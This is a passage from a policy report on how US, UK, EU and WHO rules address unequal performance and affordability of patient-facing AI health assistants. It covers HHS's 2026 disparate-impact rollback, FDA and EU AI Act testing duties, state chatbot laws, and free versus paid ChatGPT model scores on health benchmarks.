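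On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a rule that ended this. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately. The rule also removed a requirement for organisations that had discriminated to take steps to overcome the effects, and a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race when a group was not getting adequate service.

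HHS argued that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so the old regulations went further than Congress had allowed. It also argued that liability for unequal results, known as disparate-impact liability, encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Paula Stannard, director of the Office for Civil Rights, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". In the rule, which LeadingAge quotes, HHS added that disparate-impact liability raised constitutional concerns, caused confusion and increased compliance costs.

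The legal argument has some force, because in *Sandoval* the Supreme Court took it as settled that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. The concern about sorting people by race is less persuasive for triage. A hospital can reduce missed emergencies among Black patients by improving how its assistant recognises symptoms, without taking anyone's race into account.

Defenders of disparate-impact liability argue that some of the most harmful practices involve no provable intent. The cost-prediction software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, disadvantaged Black patients without using race. Under the old regulations, the government could have asked hospitals why they did not use a less harmful alternative. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine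 Discrimination* (2026) discusses what this may mean for racial and ethnic disparities in health.

HHS said it would consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. If an assistant missed 15% of emergencies among Black patients and 10% among White patients, that gap alone would probably not prove intent. It would be stronger evidence alongside emails in which managers decided not to fix the gap because of who it affected.

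The change may also make some remedies legally risky. A hospital could try to equalise missed emergencies by using a lower threshold for sending Black patients to hospital, as in the lung-cancer example from Coots and colleagues. HHS might regard this as intentional discrimination because it treats patients differently by race. In 2024, HHS said that covered entities could use tools to identify and address health disparities if they did not discriminate unlawfully in doing so. It is uncertain how far the current policy allows such remedies.

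### What the change may mean for Section 1557

The July rule did not amend Section 1557's own regulations, but those regulations require funding recipients to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's rules under the four older laws, including Title VI. When HHS removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules, the ban therefore also stopped applying under this part of the Section 1557 regulations for race, colour and national origin.

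A patient could argue that disparate impact by race is still illegal, because Section 1557's rule also has a general ban on discrimination, which the list of specific prohibitions does not limit. HHS is unlikely to accept this argument, because it now reads Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination, and Section 1557 takes its protection against race discrimination from Title VI.

The tool rule still requires the hospital to identify tools and reduce the risk of "discrimination". But if that word now covers only intentional discrimination by race, the duty to reduce risk could require very little of a hospital whose chatbot is unintentionally biased. The current HHS does not appear to have said how it reads this part of the rule.

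HHS's regulations on disability and age still cover some practices with discriminatory effects, and LeadingAge notes that the July change was limited to Title VI. HHS could therefore act without proving intent if an assistant missed more emergencies among disabled patients, but it would have to prove intent if the same gap were between Black and White patients. The case would be weaker for age than for disability because the law allows more exceptions for age.

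Language access may also become less secure. HHS bases the duty to help people with limited English on the ban on national-origin discrimination, citing *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). In that case, the Supreme Court relied on the kind of effects-based regulation that HHS has now removed. The language rules are still in force, but a hospital could argue that they no longer have a sound legal basis.

### Enforcement so far

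HHS does not appear to have announced an enforcement case about a patient-facing AI assistant. The nearest precedent comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when some states' guidelines for rationing hospital care put disabled or older people at a disadvantage. Six states revised their guidelines after HHS's Office for Civil Rights became involved. This suggests the office can get a decision tool changed when the criteria are written down, but a language model's criteria are much harder to inspect.

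Recent cases give some idea of HHS's current priorities. In September, HHS (2026) found that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. The same day, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. The agreement is more relevant to AI assistants, because a hospital that sends patients to a chatbot must also make sure disabled patients can communicate effectively.

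### Other US laws that can reach a consumer company

A company that Section 1557 doesn't cover is still subject to Section 1981, an 1866 federal law that bans intentional race discrimination in contracts, including those between private parties. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required claimants to prove that they would have been treated differently but for their race. A counterfactual audit tests something very similar. But Section 1981 doesn't cover discrimination by sex, age or disability, and a chatbot owner's intent is still hard to prove.

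The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private businesses that serve the public, including doctors' offices. Courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online.

State law can go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind and covers race, sex, disability, sexual orientation and primary language, among other traits, though it doesn't require a business to offer services in other languages. A successful claimant can recover at least $4,000, but most claims require proof of intentional discrimination. New Jersey's law also covers disparate impact. In January 2025, the state's civil-rights division issued guidance that applied the law to automated decision tools, including those an organisation buys from someone else.

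### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Government funding, which decides coverage under Section 1557, hardly matters in Great Britain. Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not". It can therefore cover a free chatbot from a private company as well as one from the National Health Service (NHS). The Act protects race, sex, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and several other characteristics. For services, it bans age discrimination only against people aged 18 or over, and it does not protect low income. It is less certain how the Act applies to a company that provides an assistant entirely from abroad.

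Section 19 bans indirect discrimination. If a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the provider must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A provider might argue that an assistant helps most people and that no fairer version is yet possible. That argument would be much weaker if a simple change would reduce the disadvantage.

British law is also better suited to systems whose workings nobody can explain. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap. By the same logic, a patient would have to show only that a language model misses more emergencies in one group and that this put the patient at a disadvantage,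 not why the model misses them.

Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they act. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. An NHS hospital that adopts an assistant without checking it for bias could face the same criticism.

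EU law sets minimum standards that member states put into their own laws. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct and indirect discrimination in health care and in services available to the public. A 2004 directive does much the same for sex in the supply of goods and services. Its introduction states that differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, so an assistant can ask a woman about pregnancy.

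The EU's Court of Justice has also dealt with location as a proxy for ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them, and at eye level elsewhere. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination even though the practice applied to everyone in the district, and it allowed a claim by a shopkeeper who was not Roma. An assistant that gave worse advice to people from a particular postcode could raise a similar issue.

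EU protection is narrower for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. No EU equality directive bans discrimination on these grounds in consumer services generally. The European Commission proposed one in 2008, but member states failed to agree on it for many years. National laws in many countries fill some of the gap.

The table compares how these laws apply to a company that offers an assistant directly to the public and receives no US federal health funding.

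| Law | Race | Sex | Disability | Age | Unintended effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 1557 | No | No | No | No | No |
| US: Section 1981 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US: Americans with Disabilities Act | No | No | Courts disagree | No | In part |
| California: Unruh Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly no |
| Great Britain: Equality Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adults only | Yes |
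| EU equality directives | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Broader protection still depends on someone bringing a claim. British and EU law make this somewhat easier, because once a claimant produces facts that suggest discrimination, the provider has to prove there was none. But a patient in England normally has only six months to start a case in the county court, and someone who has seen only their own conversation may never learn that other people got better advice.

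## Medical device, AI and consumer rules that require testing

Testing required by product rules can reveal unequal advice even if no patient has noticed it. A regulator that requires evidence that an assistant works can ask for that evidence in women as well as men, and in Spanish as well as English, without anyone having to prove discrimination. But the strictest of these rules apply only to products with a medical purpose, and companies have considerable control over the purpose they declare.

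### When a health chatbot is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law defines a device largely by its intended use, so a chatbot is a device if its company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It isn't a device merely because it can recognise a heart attack. If a chatbot is a device, the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

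Disclaimers therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI's rules out diagnosis and treatment, and Epstein Becker Green note that Anthropic directs users to health professionals for personal guidance. A disclaimer doesn't settle a product's intended use, though, because FDA regulations let officials infer it from the product's advertising and design and from what the company's representatives say about it. A company that advertised its chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain is a heart attack could not rely on a disclaimer.

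OpenAI's case is less clear. The company has told reporters how reliably its models direct people to emergency care, which sounds like a claim about triage, and it knows how many people ask its models health questions. The FDA does not appear to have said publicly whether facts like these outweigh the disclaimer.

Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers wellness software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers some decision support software, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026), software is likely to qualify as decision support if it relies on ordinary clinical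 information, offers options rather than commands and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate.

A patient-facing assistant can't use the decision support exclusion, because no clinician checks its reasoning. But the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against some low-risk software for patients. Its 2022 policy on software and mobile apps lists questionnaires that suggest possible conditions or recommend what kind of facility a patient should go to, which is a simple form of triage. The FDA issued the policy two months before ChatGPT appeared, and officials probably weren't thinking of a chatbot that reads a patient's medical records and answers any question.

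Some generative AI features already reach patients without FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added one to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to provide personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not require a submission to the FDA.

### What the FDA asks for by group

A company whose product falls outside FDA review doesn't have to show the agency how well it works, either overall or for any group of patients. For products that the FDA does review, its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data that reflect the intended patients and reporting performance for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company can propose another approach, but the agency can refuse to authorise a device if the evidence is too weak.

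Public records suggest that few companies have disclosed demographic data about the people in their studies. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic data. The companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries show, but a hospital or patient comparing products would not see that information.

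The 2022 version of the decision support guidance also recommended that developers describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients, and identify groups in which performance was untested or highly variable. The 2026 revision keeps many of the FDA's existing policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The advice on data and subgroups helps clinicians, who are already better placed than patients to notice a bad answer.

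In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that outlines a way to rate the risk of generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Patient-facing functions may need stricter controls because people without medical training are less likely to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

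The paper also describes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train. A developer would first test the product on benchmarks, then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. Both steps could report results by patient group. A benchmark could contain matched messages in several languages, and the clinical stage could compare how often the product misses emergencies in men and in women.

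The FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for its ideas, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part risk rating but argued that the framework should not cover tools outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, even a strict framework would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot with an effective disclaimer.

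The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they gather data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Data from the pilot could show whether a product works less well for some groups of patients, provided the company records which groups its patients belong to.

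### The health-IT rule and its fairness fields

Until 28 December 2026, a separate federal rule requires some developers to disclose how they checked their tools for fairness. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for and how well it performs.

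In the fields that concern fairness directly, the developer has to describe how well the training data represent different demographic groups, what it did to make the output fair and how it tried to reduce bias. It also has to report numerical measures of fairness in its own test data and in outside data, although it can state that some information is unavailable. ONC did not prescribe a particular measure, so one developer could report equal detection rates across groups and another equally reliable warnings, which a hospital would have difficulty comparing.

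The rule's definition of a predictive tool includes many language models because it covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions. However, ONC holds developers of certified software responsible only for tools they supply as part of that software. A hospital that buys its chatbot from another company gets no fairness information under the rule, even if the chatbot's output appears inside the certified records system. The rule also doesn't cover consumer assistants such as ChatGPT.

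In October 2026, ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the published information up to date. GAO's report to Congress on the new rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the date of 28 December.

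ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14. It still ended the AI disclosures, although a large majority of commenters on the issue objected, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

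The first reason has some force, since a label can't protect patients if nobody reads it. But some commenters replied that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, so clinicians' use of it is the wrong measure of its value. The appeal to other rules is weaker, because many decision support tools are exempt from FDA review. Hospitals are expected to look for tools that could discriminate under the anti-discrimination rule, and they will find this harder if developers no longer have to disclose what they know. A large hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power.

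### State AI and chatbot laws

Colorado came closest to a general state requirement to look for unfairness. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk AI, and the organisations using it, to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and would have required annual impact assessments. The state repealed the Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and omits the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

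The replacement still requires disclosure and record-keeping from companies whose AI contributes to "consequential decisions". Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is unclear whether the law will cover patient-facing assistants. A system that decides which patients get an appointment seems more likely to be covered than a chatbot that suggests making one. The attorney general must issue regulations by 1 January on when AI "materially influences" a decision, which may help clarify this.

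Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes opposition to the original act, including a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which the federal government joined, and an executive order of December 2025 that named the Colorado law. According to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. Levelling down could have that effect, but an assistant that recognises more emergencies in a badly served group produces fewer false results.

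Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. The Act doesn't require testing, but it gives companies some reason to test, because a company can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through its own testing. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in their care.

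California's main laws on health chatbots cover what patients are told about the source of the advice. AB 3030 requires clinics and hospitals to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. AB 489 bans AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Neither law addresses whether the advice is equally good for everyone.

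Utah's H.B. 452 covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist. According to Epstein Becker Green, it requires disclosures and limits advertising and the sale of personal information. The law also offers a defence to companies that adopt and file a detailed safety policy, which must include measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users, but it doesn't set a test for whether those measures work. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) reports that some states have begun to push back against chatbots that present themselves as doctors, so more states may act.

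### Consumer protection and the suits against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law applies to technology companies whether or not their products are medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar laws. These laws don't generally require a company to test how its product performs for different groups, but they can penalise fairness claims the company can't support.

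In 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, lacked the evidence to claim that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The settlement barred such claims without competent testing. A company that advertised a health assistant as equally accurate for every patient could face the same objection.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went beyond advertising to cover harm to customers. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly White ones, and that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security and required it to assess the risk of bias in any later system. Both cases date from the previous administration, so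 they are better evidence of what the law allows the FTC to do than of what it will do now.

Texas has applied its consumer law to medical AI. In 2024, the state settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a very low rate of serious errors. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. The settlement required Pieces to explain how it calculated such figures. A related problem could arise if a company advertised high average accuracy while knowing that its assistant often failed people with limited English.

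On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. The reported claims concern safety and honesty, not whether ChatGPT gave worse advice because of a user's race, sex, disability or income. If the states win, a court could order safety testing that reports results by group, but nothing in the claims makes that likely.

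### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, most explicitly requires evidence by group, but these requirements apply only to high-risk systems and are not yet in force. A health assistant can qualify as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an independent body, or if its use is on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services.

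The first route depends on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. As in the United States, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Officials can judge that intent from promotional material as well as instructions. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs independent approval, so an assistant sold to diagnose patients would usually be high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer may fall outside both laws.

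It is less clear whether the triage entry on the list covers a chatbot that tells someone at home to go to hospital. The wording better fits a system that assesses patients as they arrive at an emergency department. A hospital can also make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk by giving it a new purpose. For example, if a hospital sets one up to sort emergency patients, it takes on the provider's legal duties.

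Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. They must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, if other data would not be enough. This partly solves the problem that a company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

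The technical documentation, which goes to regulators, must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" for whom the provider designed the system. Under Article 13, the instructions, which go to organisations that use the system, must also give performance for particular groups where appropriate. A patient who uses an assistant privately doesn't count as one of these users, so may never see the group results. The Act also doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. A provider could report that its assistant catches 92% of emergencies in one group and 85% in another, and the regulator would have to judge whether that gap was acceptable.

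These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies often replace the language model behind a chatbot, so a chatbot may not stay exempt for long. A larger uncertainty is whether the high-risk requirements will apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 that they should not, on the grounds that device law already covers these products.

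Device law is less specific about fairness. A manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that its product works in the patients it is intended for. An assistant sold to everyone but tested only on young adults would not meet that standard. But the regulation doesn't generally require the evidence to be broken down by race or language.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Epstein Becker Green connect these exclusions to the AI Act, but the Act can't be the whole explanation, because it isn't law in Switzerland or the United Kingdom and its high-risk duties did not apply anywhere in January. Europe's strict privacy rules for health data may also have played a part. The July version was also limited to the United States. People in Europe can still get AI health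 advice by asking ordinary ChatGPT about symptoms such as chest pain.

### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations do not specifically require results by group. A 2024 independent review of equity in medical devices found that devices could work less well for some groups and warned that AI could worsen existing inequalities. In response, the government said the MHRA now asked applicants for approval of new devices to describe how they would address bias. Manufacturers can still sell some lower-risk software on their own declaration, so they may never be asked about bias.

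The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the clearest recommendation but cannot enforce it. Its guidance on large multimodal models, the family of AI that includes current chatbots, was first published in 2024. It recommends that governments require independent audits after release when companies deploy such a model on a large scale. The auditors should publish their results, broken down by type of user, for instance by age, race or disability. Unlike device law, this recommendation applies whether or not a company says its chatbot has a medical purpose.

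The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it require results by group? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA device law | Makers of products with a medical purpose | Not generally; draft guidance recommends them | Yes; the guidance is not binding |
| US: health-IT transparency rule | Developers of certified record software, for tools they supply | Yes, though some fields may be marked unavailable | Until 28 December 2026 |
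| US: FTC Act | Most companies | No, but a settlement or order can require bias testing | Yes |
| Colorado: S.B. 26-189 | Companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| Texas: AI governance act | Developers and users of AI | No | Yes |
| California: AB 3030 and AB 489 | Health care providers (AB 3030); companies offering AI systems (AB 489) | No | Yes |
| Utah: H.B. 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | No | Yes |
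| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Yes, in technical documentation | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for devices |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Makers of products with a medical purpose | Not generally; evidence must fit the intended patients | Yes |
| Great Britain: Medical Devices Regulations | Makers of products with a medical purpose | Not generally; the MHRA asks some applicants about bias | Yes |
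| WHO guidance | Nobody; it advises governments and companies | Recommends published results by group | Not law |

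## Affordability and access for people with few resources

Rules on discrimination, medical devices and consumer protection do not require a company to make its assistant affordable or to ensure that patients can pay for the care it recommends. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health, however, calls for the widest possible equitable access, whatever a person's income. The United Nations committee that oversees the treaty right to health has held since 2000 that health services must be affordable for everyone, although the United States has never ratified that treaty. In the KFF podcast episode *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities AI health tools are supposed to serve should help govern them.

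In *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Barnhart and colleagues base their case for wide access on solidarity, which they define as a commitment to carry costs and share benefits with others because everyone is vulnerable to disease and injury. OpenAI gave a different reason for wide access when it lifted the limit on free text chats in August 2026, writing that "access shapes opportunity," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*.

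The demand combines three claims: everyone should be able to get an assistant, free users should get advice as safe as paying users get, and people who can't pay for care should be able to use the advice. A company could give everyone access and still give free users worse advice. It could also give everyone excellent advice that many can't afford to follow.

### What people can get without paying

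ChatGPT is unusually easy to use without paying. Free users can send unlimited text messages, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), and those in the United States can link their medical records, a feature that Microsoft and Anthropic offer only to subscribers. The table combines Engadget's account with the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and the voice limits OpenAI (2026) set in September.

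| Plan | US price per month | Main chat model, August 2026 | Daily voice use | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Limited; smaller voice model | Yes |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 hours; smaller voice model | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 hours; full voice model | No |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 hours or unlimited; full voice model | No |

OpenAI says it doesn't show ads in conversations about personal health. The limit on uploads probably matters more than ads, because a free user can describe a rash at any length but can upload only a limited number of photos of it. Free accounts also have less memory and a smaller context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once), so the assistant is more likely to lose track of a long medical history.

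Even a free assistant requires a device and an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 23% in low-income countries. In the United States, a Pew survey published in 2024 found that 57% of adults with household incomes under $30,000 had broadband at home, compared with 95% of those with at least $100,000. A federal programme that took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million households ended in 2024 when its money ran out.

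Disabled people are also less likely to have the necessary devices. In a 2021 Pew survey, 72% of disabled adults in the United States owned a smartphone, compared with 88% of other adults. Voice mode can help people who have difficulty reading or typing, but they will reach its limits sooner because they rely on it more. Someone with a severe tremor who speaks every message may run out of free voice time, while someone who types the same messages does not reach the text limit.

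### Whether free users get worse advice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives fairly direct evidence on this by reporting the free and paid models' scores, adjusted for answer length, on four versions of HealthBench, the company's test based on physicians' criteria. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for free users.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (previous free model) | Luna (free) | Sol (paid) | Sol's lead over Luna |
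|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 | 2.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 | 9.9 |

The paid model's lead on the main test is slightly smaller than the improvement free users got from the August update. The lead is much larger on HealthBench Professional, which uses queries from clinicians. Few patients write like clinicians, but some have equally complicated problems, such as several illnesses and a long list of drugs. Chronic illness is more common among people with low incomes, so some of the patients who would benefit most from the paid model may be among those least able to afford it.

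Luna and Sol seem closer in factual accuracy on high-stakes prompts. On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Sol's was roughly 60% lower. On two other sets of prompts, Luna's error rate was only about 30% lower, while Sol's was again about 60% lower.

These results don't show whether Luna misses more emergencies than Sol. OpenAI or an outside researcher could find out by giving both models the same triage vignettes, using the settings each plan offers. The settings matter because paying users can choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, while free users have only a "Think" button.

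The gap between free and paid models also changes quickly. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which was free, performed about as well on health tests as the company's most advanced reasoning models. By late July, paying users had Sol, which OpenAI described as its strongest model yet for health. On 24 November, the company began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's main chat tab (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026), so the August scores may no longer describe what free or paying users get.

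### What a better answer costs

The cost of running a model is a weak reason for giving free users less safe advice. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. Suppose a health question and its context take up 1,000 tokens and the answer takes up 700:

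Sol: (1,000 × $2 + 700 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.009

Astra: (1,000 × $8 + 700 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.036

Astra, the better model, costs less than three cents more per question than Sol, although long reasoning would raise the cost of both. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions every week asked one question, using Astra instead of Sol would add about $8 million a week at these prices. That is about $1.40 per person per year, or $420 million in total. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges, and they are falling. On a test of professional work, Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost.

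### Advice that people can afford to follow

Some people who have trouble getting care turn to AI assistants. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, cites KFF data showing that 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their health in the past year, compared with 31% of insured adults. The gap is wider for mental health. In KFF's poll, one in four users with household incomes under $40,000 said having no regular provider was a major reason for turning to AI.

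*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 adults. In households earning less than $24,000, 32% had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

Evidence on rural use is more limited. Barnhart and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of about 600,000 health messages a week from rural communities in the United States. Without knowing how many people sent them, readers cannot tell whether rural residents rely on ChatGPT more than city residents do.

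Advice to have a scan is of little use to someone who can't pay for one. EMARKETER's *Almost half of US consumers expect to have trouble paying healthcare bills* describes a 2025 survey in which 30% of US adults had skipped a test or procedure that a physician had recommended in the past year because of its cost. They would probably be at least as likely to skip one that a chatbot recommended. West Health's *Americans’ Ability to Afford Healthcare Falls to Five-Year Low* (2026) reports that only 49% of Americans can consistently afford care and prescription drugs. The problem may be getting worse, because extra federal subsidies for health insurance expired at the end of 2025. The Urban Institute, which Barnhart and colleagues cite, estimated that this would leave 4.8 million more people uninsured in 2026.

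An assistant can't lower these costs, but it can tell patients about cheaper ways to follow its advice. In the United States, about 1,400 federally funded health centres adjust their fees to a patient's income, and federal tax law requires non-profit hospitals to have a financial assistance policy. The assistant would need current information, because a patient could lose a day's pay to visit a clinic that has closed.

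Barnhart and colleagues warn that even accurate information can do harm when people can't afford their medicine. Someone trying to make a prescription last might ask what happens if they miss a dose. If the assistant correctly answers that the immediate risk is low, the person may feel reassured and keep skipping doses, which can be fatal in diseases such as diabetes. Barnhart and colleagues present this as an anticipated risk, not one that anyone has measured. Refusing to answer could be worse, since the person may skip the dose anyway. A better answer would explain which doses are dangerous to miss, ask whether cost is the problem and suggest cheaper sources.

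### The case that cheap AI narrows health gaps

The argument for wide access as a way to reduce inequality depends on five premises:

1. People with low incomes have less access to medical advice than people with high incomes.
2. They can get an assistant for little or nothing.
3. They make better decisions with it than they would without it.
4. They can get the care it recommends.
5. They gain more from it than people with high incomes do.

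Without the last premise, everyone could become healthier while the gap between rich and poor stayed the same or grew.

There is little doubt that access to care is lacking. Barnhart and colleagues note that more than 150 rural US hospitals have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2010. Assistants are also available when clinics are closed, and seven in ten of the health conversations in OpenAI's report took place outside clinic hours. Most Americans can use an assistant, except those without a suitable device or connection.

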